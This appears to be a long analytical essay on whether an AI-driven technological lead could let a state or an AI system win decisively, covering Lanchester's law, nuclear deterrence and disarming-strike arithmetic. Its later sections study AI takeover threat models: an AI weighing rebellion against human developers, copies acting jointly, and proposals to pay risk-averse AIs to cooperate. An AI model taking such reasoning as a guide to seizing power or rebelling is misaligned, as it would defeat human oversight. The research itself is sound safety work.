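
dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The difference aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle because both terms fall at the same rate, 2abAB. A wins if aA² is greater than bB². If B has three times as many units, B² is nine times A², so each of A's units must be more than nine times as effective as each of B's.

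The law also gives the number of units the winner has left, which is √(A² − (b/a)B²) if A wins. Suppose 1,000 units face 3,000. If the smaller force is nine times as effective per unit, both sides are wiped out. At ten times, it wins but keeps only 316 units, and at ninety times it keeps 949. A force barely good enough to win loses most of its units, which lowers V, so a larger lead raises V as well as p.

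Under this law, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit and to the square of the number of units. Doubling the number of drones therefore does as much good as making each one four times as effective, so an AI system that can run factories might help an attacker more than one that can design a better drone. If each year of lead doubled the effectiveness of every unit, a force outnumbered three to one would need a lead of a little over three years to match its opponent, and one outnumbered ten to one would need more than six and a half.

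The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. When fighters can only meet one on one, as with swords in a narrow pass, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the smaller force needs only three times the effectiveness rather than nine. The equations are also deterministic, so under the square law A's chance of victory jumps from zero to certainty once its units are more than nine times as effective. In a real war neither side knows the effectiveness of its weapons exactly, which turns the jump into a gradual rise, something like the base-case curve.

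### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead wins wars is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition at best roughly matched it in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

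If each side had started with 3,000 tanks and only tanks had fought, the square law would imply that each coalition tank was nearly fifty times as effective as an Iraqi one. Because the law squares numbers, an enemy with seven times as many tanks would cancel even that advantage. The fiftyfold figure is also an overestimate, because six weeks of bombing had destroyed nearly half of Iraq's tanks before the ground attack.

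Military scholars disagree about how much technology contributed to the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) contrasts those who consider technology decisive with a smaller group who think training and skill mattered more. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that neither explanation works alone. Lack of skill is not enough, because many earlier armies fought as badly as Iraq's without suffering such a defeat. Technology is not enough either, because the United States Marines, whose tanks dated from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army, whose tanks were far more modern. Biddle argued that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, gave the new weapons openings that a competent defender would not have allowed.

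Biddle's best evidence comes from a single engagement, the Battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry unit destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to Iraqi fire. Analysts reconstructed the battle on a computer and reran it under different conditions. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), a reply to his critics, Biddle reported that American losses rose about tenfold when the Americans were given older technology. He also concluded that without the Iraqi errors, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the high numbers planners had expected before the war.

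One critic, Daryl Press, argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough. He wrote that Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin hit American ones at close range but couldn't penetrate their armour. Biddle answered that at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than eleven hits there, and that Iraqi fire still destroyed four American tanks. But a simulation of a single battle is weak evidence for Biddle's theory of the whole war, and the Marines with their old tanks still had modern aircraft overhead.

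Much of this dispute is about losses, since few doubted that the coalition would win. In the decision rule, Biddle's argument bears more on V than on p, because the same technological lead might still have brought victory against a skilled defender, but with much heavier losses. His later book, *Military Power*, claims more generally that how an army uses its forces matters more than technology or numbers, according to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of it.

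This weakens the analogy with AI without refuting it. A rival that competently used systems a few months older would be a much harder opponent than the Iraqi army. But AI might supply skill as well as weapons, by planning operations and spotting the enemy's mistakes, so a large lead could produce both of the imbalances that Biddle thinks were necessary. The coalition also achieved less than world domination, since it drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

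### Cortés and Pizarro

Local allies and epidemics must account for much of the Spanish success against the Aztec and Inca empires, as the objectors in the reading group said. By the square law, a few hundred soldiers facing an army a hundred times as large would each have to be 10,000 times as effective as an enemy soldier to match it. Even under the more forgiving rule for hand-to-hand fighting, they would have to be 100 times as effective. Steel and horses gave the Spanish a great advantage, but hardly a hundredfold one. The Spanish also took rulers hostage, which let them avoid some of the fighting.

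Kokotajlo, who joined that discussion years later, thought the objection missed the point because an AI system could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge when the war ended, without fighting humanity as a whole. This is a good reply to the claim that a small attacker must outproduce the world. It is weaker support for the claim that a short lead is enough, because the Spanish were thousands of years ahead in some technologies. People in Europe and Mesopotamia had used wheeled vehicles since about 3500 BC, for example, but these reached the Americas only after Columbus. And when the opponents are other states with their own AI systems, the same potential allies can join the other side.

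## Why retaliation raises the required lead

Unlike Iraq in 1991, a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without winning a battle, so even a far stronger attacker may not be safe. Such a state has a secure second strike if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. This requires weapons that an attacker can't find, can't reach or can't destroy all at once. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

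In the decision rule, retaliation mainly lowers V, because the attacker pays for its victory with its own cities. If it cuts V from 1 to 0.7 in the base case, then

p* = (0.5 − 0.05)/(0.7 − 0.05) ≈ 0.69,

and the required lead rises from 11.6 months to about 15. A failed attack would bring retaliation too, but the base case already leaves the loser with very little. Cutting F from 0.05 to zero as well adds less than half a month. If retaliation would cost the victor 0.5 or more, no lead is enough.

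*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for how large the prize must be before a nuclear first strike breaks even:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost of acting. If I is negligible, an attacker with a 90% chance of disarming its enemy needs a prize worth at least a ninth of the damage it risks. With even odds, the prize must be worth as much as the damage. The paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and the loser could not retaliate. But whether AGI could take away a rival's second strike is exactly what the experts dispute.

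### Wrestling matches and auctions

James Fearon, whose model of war appeared earlier as a version of the decision rule, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons in Kreps and colleagues. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army, more than because of the size of their explosions.

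His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, although the United States has thousands more warheads. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. That is ten times the income gap Sytsma used as a benchmark, yet it has given them little power to coerce the North on matters the North cares about.

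North Korea is an imperfect test of the theory. Its conventional missiles can also hit Seoul, as Fearon acknowledges, and it has had a defence treaty with China since 1961. Also, nobody invaded it in the half century between the Korean War armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006.

Fearon compares conventional wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, so a stronger side can beat an opponent who cares more about winning. When both sides have a secure second strike, the contest is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can then outbid a stronger rival. Kim Jong Un, for example, plausibly cares more about keeping power than any American president cares about removing him. An auction can still end in disaster, and the risk is greater when both sides care a lot about the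 issue, as they might over Taiwan.

An auction also weakens the link between a lead and the chance of victory. If V is 0.7 and each extra month of lead improves the odds only half as much as on the base-case curve, the required lead rises from 15 months to 18.5.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker could avoid retaliation by destroying all the enemy's nuclear weapons first, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". Suppose the enemy has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

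| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

To have a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker must fail in no more than about one attempt in 2,850. Raising the success rate per warhead from 90% to 99% would be an enormous military achievement, but it would hardly help an attacker that can't accept a single explosion. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases that attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from one in twenty to three in four. A growing technological lead may therefore make little difference to such an attacker for years before it greatly improves the chance of escaping retaliation.

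Missile defence helps the attacker because a retaliating warhead must survive the strike and then get past the defences. If the strike destroys 99% of the warheads and the attacker's own defences stop 90% of the rest, each warhead gets through with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as in the third row of the table. The defender can respond by building more warheads. Increasing the number from 300 to 600 lowers the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 74% to 55%.

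### When failures have a common cause

These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', but many warheads share a vehicle. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200. Suppose the 300 warheads sit on ten vehicles with thirty each, and the attacker destroys each vehicle with probability 0.99. The average number of surviving warheads is still three, but the chance that none survives rises from 5% to 90%. If any warheads do survive, there will be at least thirty of them.

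The attacker's mistakes can also have a common cause. Its software might mistake decoys for real launchers, or its information about the enemy's communications might be out of date. Suppose an error like this has a 10% chance of occurring and would leave half the warheads intact, and that without it the attacker destroys each warhead with probability 0.9999. The chance of complete success is then about 87%. Better missiles cannot raise it above 90%, because they would not prevent the shared error, and the attacker would still have a 10% chance of facing about 150 warheads.

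A defender can also have a single point of failure. If an attacker could stop launch orders from getting through, it might not matter how many warheads survived. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in a commentary that American nuclear weapons can't be hacked directly because they are not networked, but that the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, if only by delaying it.

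States have prepared for an attack that kills their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to have been killed. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. Such a system would make a disarming strike less tempting, but it could also start a war if it malfunctioned.

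### The case that deterrence will survive

Fearon argues that AGI would end mutual vulnerability only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely.

His main reason is that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody can rehearse it. An air traffic system is also complex, but its operators learn from running it every day. A disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to stop it. Planners could run simulations, and AGI might improve them, but it would be hard to tell whether the improved forecasts were more accurate or just more convincing. Cyberattacks are also hard to rehearse. Winter-Levy points out that a trial run against the real network could look like the start of a war, and a model of the network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it.

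The defender can also deliberately make the problem harder by building decoys, or by moving its forces according to coin tosses that no outsider can see. AGI can't predict a coin toss if it lacks the necessary information. If missile defences became very good, states would look for other ways to deliver their weapons, such as placing them in or near the enemy's territory before a war. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

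Fearon admits that he has no answer to some hypothetical AI capabilities. If AGI could brainwash the people who control a country's arsenal, deterrence would fail, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's top five problems. He objects to arguments that meet every countermeasure with another imagined capability. The LawAI commentary similarly calls the belief in arbitrarily powerful AI the second most common mistake in the debate, after underrating what AI can do.

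This is a fair complaint about method, but it doesn't show where the limits are. Fearon's stronger point is that even if AGI made a disarming strike feasible, a government would have to believe this before trying it, and would have no test results to go on. An attacker that needs to be 95% sure of escaping retaliation might never reach that confidence, even if the true chance of escaping it were 99%.

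### Would a better computer help?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. An attacker looking for hidden weapons has to combine incomplete and sometimes misleading reports from many kinds of sensor, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. According to Fearon, Geist thinks this might be true even of quantum computers.

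In an interview carried by the public radio station KBIA (2023), Geist explained that reasoning under uncertainty is hard in this sense, and that a bigger computer can't make up for missing knowledge. More computing power or a better algorithm might help with the first problem, but if two hypotheses fit the data equally well, we can only decide between them with new data.

Intractability results usually apply to the hardest cases or to exact answers. Predicting how a protein folds is intractable in some simplified models, but Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the structures of most real proteins well. Similarly, a rough answer to the sensor problem might be enough to find most launchers. Geist could reply that a defender, unlike a protein, is trying to hide, so it can choose the hard cases and could use AI to design better deceptions. He could also reply that finding most of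 the launchers isn't enough for a splendid first strike. His argument is therefore stronger if the attacker needs complete success than if it is willing to absorb some retaliation. Winter-Levy shares many of Geist's doubts but says he isn't sure he would go as far.

### The case that AI could erode it

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines better sensors that locate the quietest submarines, millions or billions of tiny drones that infiltrate and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *Demonstrating Restraint* also names Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who have claimed that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence.

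Aschenbrenner lists many possible routes, and an attacker needs only a combination that works, but he doesn't estimate how completely any of them would work. As an example of good missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. A defence that good would still let through about three of 300 nuclear warheads.

Worries about disarming strikes predate the current interest in AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that they renewed the warning in 2023. They argue that greater accuracy has made protected weapons easier to destroy and that better sensors are making hidden ones easier to find. AI would speed up both trends.

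Accuracy also affects how many people a strike would kill. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, draws on Lieber and Press (2017) to argue that precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. For an attacker that counts foreign deaths as a loss, the lower death toll raises V even if expected retaliation stays the same.

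Pimpale mainly argues that cost, more than physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s for whichever country is ahead. In his example, interceptors then cost $100,000 each, and defence becomes cheaper than attack.

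The figures don't quite support Pimpale. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components, although he argues that much of the price of components also covers engineering and testing.

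However, a rich enough attacker can afford interceptors even if they cost more than missiles. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, so the United States could in principle spend ten dollars for every dollar Russia spent on missiles. Rapid growth from AI would make this easier. The defender's best response is probably to build decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors.

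### Moves and countermoves

In their 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say they expect AI to help attackers but doubt that it will make a disarming strike reliable. AI could greatly shrink the area in which an attacker has to look for a mobile launcher, but the defender can respond without advanced AI by covering roads with netting, building fake launchers or driving the real ones faster. Submarines are even harder to find because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and seawater blocks most signals, and an attacker would have to find all of them at once. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least twenty years.

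They are also sceptical about missile defence. A system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles could cost the United States around $3.5 trillion over twenty years, and it would not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

The same facts can be read more pessimistically, because countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt to them. For a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. That advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike, but faster progress might leave a rival more exposed before it can adapt.

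The length of such a window depends on how soon the rival notices the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker needs twelve months to build a new tracking system and its rival needs eighteen to make its forces safe again. If the rival notices the work immediately, it is exposed for six months. If it notices only when the system is ready, it is exposed for eighteen. The rival would easily notice sensors spread across an ocean but might miss better analysis of data the attacker already collects, so a lead in software could be more dangerous than a lead in heavy industry.

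*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic forces generally take a very long time to modify, so a defender might not keep up if science accelerated. It still judges that constant innovation could probably preserve an ability to retaliate with unacceptable consequences, at the risk of a destabilising arms race. A defender that fears for its weapons may also let lower-ranking officers launch them, which makes accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states confident in their second strike to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

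The attacker needs time to adopt a new technology too, and a president would have to be willing to rely on it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe the claim, and might not attack even if he believed it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below unacceptably disastrous levels, which would require meeting demanding technical conditions. It reports that a forthcoming study by Coates finds that, for this reason, a country would be unlikely to gain such an advantage by being the only one with powerful AI.

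The sceptics seem to have the stronger case about complete success against a large, well-hidden arsenal, at least while the defender has years to respond. Their case is weaker for a small arsenal, a sudden breakthrough or an attacker that would accept some losses.

### How much damage is unacceptable?

By the end of his term, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, held that the United States could deter a Soviet attack if, even after absorbing a first strike, it could destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He used this standard of "assured destruction" partly to decide when the country had enough weapons. His department estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of its industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise the deaths to 39% but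 destroy almost no more industry.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought the threat of much less destruction would deter real leaders. He wrote in 1969 that they would consider it a catastrophic blunder to make a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities. The American treatment of North Korea, a country that could not come close to inflicting McNamara's levels of destruction, fits Bundy's view.

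However, the United States has little to gain from conquering North Korea. Deterring the base-case attacker takes damage of 0.5, but damage of 0.01 is enough to deter an attacker that would gain only 0.01 from victory. Small arsenals have deterred great powers in disputes over limited prizes, which is only weak evidence that they would deter a state that expected to win control of the world.

McNamara's levels might not deter such a state either, if it cared only about resources. The base-case attacker owns half the world's resources. If retaliation destroyed half of what it owned, it would lose 0.25 and still have 0.75 after a victory, more than the 0.5 it expects from waiting. Its required lead would be about 14 months, or less if it expected to rebuild. Three warheads would destroy a far smaller share of its resources and barely change its decision. A few warheads would deter an attacker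 with this much to gain only if it valued the people in its cities, or its own survival in office, far more than their share of the world's output.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on whether it is worth reducing retaliation without eliminating it. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The other school, whose approach has long been American policy, favours "damage limitation" and sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. The first school thinks V in the decision rule collapses once a few warheads get through, while the second thinks it falls gradually. If the second school is right, a technological lead makes attack more attractive long before a splendid first strike is possible.

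Even an attacker that regards any retaliation as a disaster may not need to be certain of avoiding it. Suppose it is sure to win, and that victory is worth 1 without retaliation and R with it. This is the original rule with R in place of F, so the attacker needs a chance of escaping retaliation above

(W − R)/(1 − R).

If W is 0.5 and retaliation would cut the value of victory to 0.4 (R = 0.4), an attacker needs only a 17% chance of escaping retaliation. If retaliation would make victory worthless (R = 0), it needs a 50% chance. It would need a 95% chance if R were −9, meaning that it would much rather lose everything it owns than rule the world after such a retaliation. Many leaders may feel this way about losing their cities. Winter-Levy's claim that an attacker needs to be close to 100% certain is right for them, but not for an attacker that sees the loss of a city mainly as a loss of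 property.

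## How much risk the attacker accepts

How much better odds a risk-averse attacker needs depends on its utility curve, which gives a number for how much an agent values each quantity of resources. If the curve is a straight line, as in the base case, the agent values every extra unit equally and is risk-neutral. If the curve flattens as resources grow, the agent is risk-averse and prefers a sure share to a gamble with the same average. If the curve gets steeper, the agent seeks risk. As in Ellsberg's version of the decision rule, the utility u of each outcome replaces the outcome itself:

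p* = (u(W) − u(F))/(u(V) − u(F)).

Take square-root utility. The base-case values of 0.5 for waiting, 0.05 for defeat and 1 for victory become 0.707, 0.224 and 1, so

p* = (0.707 − 0.224)/(1 − 0.224) ≈ 0.62.

With the more sharply curved utility function −1/x, the same outcomes have utilities of −2, −20 and −1. Defeat would lower this attacker's utility by 18 and victory would raise it by only 1, so p* is 18/19, or about 0.95.

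| Utility of a share x | Sure share worth as much as a coin toss between 0.05 and 1 | p* | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (seeks risk) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 7.6 months |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 11.6 months |
| √x | 0.37 | 0.62 | 14.0 months |
| ln x | 0.22 | 0.77 | 16.8 months |
| −1/x | 0.10 | 0.95 | 23.6 months |
| 1 − e^(−10x) | 0.12 | 0.99 | 30.0 months |

The curve in the last row levels off so early that an attacker who owns half the world gets over 99% of the utility of owning all of it.

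Risk aversion raises the required lead only because waiting is safe in the base case. If waiting is instead a coin toss between 0.05 and 0.95, its average is still 0.5 and the risk-neutral attacker's p* is still 0.47. But p* for the attacker with utility −1/x falls from 0.95 to 0.50, and its required lead falls from 23.6 months to 12. A risk-averse government that sees danger in both attacking and waiting may therefore be about as ready to attack as a risk-neutral one.

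### Bostrom's contrast between people and machines

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would. Much of his argument is about risk. People and governments get less from each extra unit of most resources, so they turn down bets that would only break even on average. A person won't usually stake all their money on a coin toss to double it, and a state won't usually stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. With square-root utility and nothing left after a loss, the person would need at least a 71% chance of winning, and the state at least 32%.

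Human organisations also follow rules that don't maximise anything. They may settle for a result that is good enough, or refuse some actions whatever the benefit. They also worry that their own allies might betray them. Dialogue Review retells Bostrom's example of a movement with 60% support, which could disenfranchise the other 40%. The movement's members have to ask what would then stop a faction within the 60% from turning on the rest.

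Bostrom argues that an AI system need not have any of these restraints. A commenter in Katja Grace's reading group applied this to the American nuclear monopoly. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI system that was neither risk-averse nor bound by moral rules might have taken it, especially if it had ambitions for the far future.

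It is hard to dispute the argument that an AI system could be more willing than a state to risk an attack. Whether it would be more willing depends on how strong the restraints on states are and whether AI systems will lack them.

### States that expect to lose

People who avoid risk when they stand to gain often seek it when they stand to lose. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory around this finding in 1979. In one of their experiments, 80% of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble.

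According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at about x^0.88 and a loss of x at about −2.25x^0.88. Suppose a state that holds half the world expects its share to fall to 0.3 if it waits. If it has accepted the decline, its reference point is 0.3 and its p* is 0.48. If it still regards 0.5 as rightfully its own, waiting counts as a loss and p* drops to 0.34. The required lead then falls from 11.6 months to 9.4, although the state's prospects are the same in both cases. These figures leave out the theory's separate adjustment for how people misjudge probabilities.

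The political scientist Rose McDermott used prospect theory to explain why President Carter, usually a cautious leader, approved a risky attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. Such explanations are hard to test. The experiments behind the theory mostly involved individuals choosing between modest or imaginary sums, and a historian can pick the reference point that fits what the leader did. Still, Bostrom's premise seems most reliable for a state content with its position and least reliable for a declining state, which is the kind most likely to consider a preventive attack.

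### Leaders who don't share the risk

A country's attitude to risk may also matter less than its leader's. Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in office. He is sure to stay after a victory, sure to fall after a defeat, and has a 30% chance of staying if he waits. He does better by attacking once his chance of victory exceeds 30% (p* = 0.30), which requires a lead of 8.6 months, however much his citizens dislike risk. A ruler with a 95% chance of staying in office if he waits would need a lead of 23.8 months.

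In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that leaders of partly repressive regimes may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. A disastrous defeat would be little worse for them, so they have reason to keep gambling on a war that is going badly. Institutions that hold leaders accountable for failure can therefore encourage risk once failure looks likely. Goemans's main case was Germany in the First World War.

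### Fear of a split

The fear that allies will turn on each other mainly deters attackers who are already risk-averse. If two equal partners together hold half the world, each has a quarter now, would have half after a joint victory, and would keep 2.5% after a defeat. Their thresholds are the same as in the table above, because the risk-neutral, square-root and −1/x attackers respond only to the ratios between outcomes.

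Suppose the partners might fight each other after winning, with equal chances, and that the winner of this second struggle would take 97.5% of the world and the loser 2.5%. Each partner still gets half the world on average, so the possibility doesn't change a risk-neutral partner's decision. With square-root utility, a 50% chance of such a struggle raises p* from 0.62 to 0.71. With utility −1/x, an 11% chance is enough to make victory worth no more than waiting, so no lead justifies the attack.

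A real power struggle would also destroy something of value, so even risk-neutral allies would have a reason to hesitate. But the example suggests that the restraints Bostrom describes are not independent, since without risk aversion, much of the fear of a split also disappears.

Developers run many copies of the same AI model, and these copies may not act as the single agent, with nothing to fear from itself, that the argument assumes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers two extremes. At one, copies care about each other's resources as much as their own and would act as one. At the other, each copy cares only about what it receives, so a joint takeover would raise the same question of who gets what afterwards.

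### Must an AI system be risk-neutral?

The standard axioms of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, imply that a consistent agent maximises expected utility, but they allow its utility to rise more slowly as its resources grow, or to have an upper limit. An AI system can therefore maximise expected utility perfectly and still be very risk-averse about resources.

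How much the attacker values extra resources depends on what it wants them for. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible and could always turn one unit of resources into one paperclip, it would be risk-neutral. If it wanted to prove a particular theorem, the first data centre would help a lot, but the thousandth would hardly help at all.

An easily satisfied system may still attack if it expects to fall short of what it needs. An attacker that needs 40% of the world and has no use for more has no reason to attack while it expects to keep 50%. But if it expects to fall to 30%, waiting is as bad as defeat, so it should attack if it has any chance of success. The same is true of human organisations that settle for "good enough".

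### Paying an AI system to cooperate

To protect people from AI systems with the wrong goals, Thornley and MacAskill propose that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse about resources and then pay them to cooperate. A risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only in exchange for more than half of it, but a risk-averse system might accept a small, reliable payment.

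They recommend the utility curve

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where x is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility can never exceed 1, however large the prize. Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing and a successful one gives it practically unlimited wealth. If it thinks the chance of receiving a promised payment x is q, then

p* = q(1 − e^(−αx)).

A system with a chance p of taking over, and a chance q of being paid if it cooperates, will cooperate if the payment exceeds (1/α) ln(q/(q − p)), where α measures its aversion to risk. In Forethought's example, α is 0.01, p is 50% and q is 51%, so $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day if paid as a wage. If the system were 90% sure of receiving the money, $82 would be enough.

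The developers wouldn't have to set α precisely. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to $3.94 million, which might still be a bargain for the labour of a superintelligence. But a system that was too risk-averse might steal a trivial sum that it was nearly sure to get. Given a choice between a 51% chance of $394 and a 99% chance of stealing $10, it would steal once α passed about 0.07.

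The proposal's main limit is that, in the formula, p* can't rise above q however large the payment. No payment will therefore satisfy a system that is more confident of taking over than of being paid. On the base-case curve, a system that was 90% sure of payment would rebel whatever the amount offered once its lead passed 20.8 months. If it were 99% sure, that threshold would rise to 30.4 months. Forethought accepts that the method won't restrain extremely powerful systems. It hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker ones, which could reveal bad goals or help make their successors safe.

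### Objections to risk-averse AI

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that making AI systems risk-averse would remove warning shots. Reckless systems might attempt takeovers that failed and alerted people to the danger, whereas risk-averse ones would wait until nobody could stop them. The reply was that a system that accepted payment to reveal its bad goals would provide the same evidence without the damage. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a defender added that a risk-neutral system would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of succeeding, perhaps more than 1%, and that this was a lot of risk to accept for a warning.

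I think the reply works only if the system trusts the offer and has goals it can pursue with money. It is better supported against a narrower objection from a commenter on the EA Forum, who worried that paying systems to confess would reward false confessions. Paying workers to leave a union, for example, would encourage them to join one first. Under the proposed scheme, developers would avoid this by giving the system money first, say $1,000, and seeing what it spent the money on.

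A deeper problem is that the recommended curve has an upper limit but no lower limit, so the system would care enormously about avoiding disasters. Forethought imagines a system that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. It might even try to take over just to prevent red paperclips from being made.

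One answer is that payment would let the system soften a disaster, which it values almost as much as preventing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster, which a successful takeover would remove. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, attempting one leaves a 10% chance of the full disaster. If the system cooperates and has a 51% chance of being paid, the chance of a disaster it can't soften is 9.8%, so it narrowly prefers to cooperate. This depends on the money still being useful in a disaster. If the system feared that humans would delete it, payment wouldn't help, and waiting would look like the dangerous gamble described earlier.

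Critics also doubt that an intelligent system would keep preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. The preference seems foolish, and the system might reason its way out of it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such preferences are strange but consistent. Most kinds of risk-averse agent would accept a long enough series of favourable bets even if they refused each one alone, because the losses would probably even out. An agent with the recommended curve that refuses each of a set of independent bets also refuses the whole set. Its choices also don't depend on its wealth, so it wouldn't take more risks as it got richer.

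### Can training make a system risk-averse?

Developers can offer a system real gambles over small sums but not over the world, so risk aversion learned at low stakes has to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical choices. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked it to choose between a likely modest payment and a less likely astronomical prize. Before training, the model chose the safer option about 2% of the time. Training it on worked examples raised this to 70%, while two other methods raised it to 52% and 39%.

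The effect is large, but the best versions still took the reckless option about a third of the time, so a system with many chances to rebel would soon take one.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of the desired character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as though these descriptions were always in the prompt. None of the training used the format of the later test. When the researchers changed that format, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the same models trained on worked examples or preferred answers. On the two Gemma models, those older methods did as well or better.

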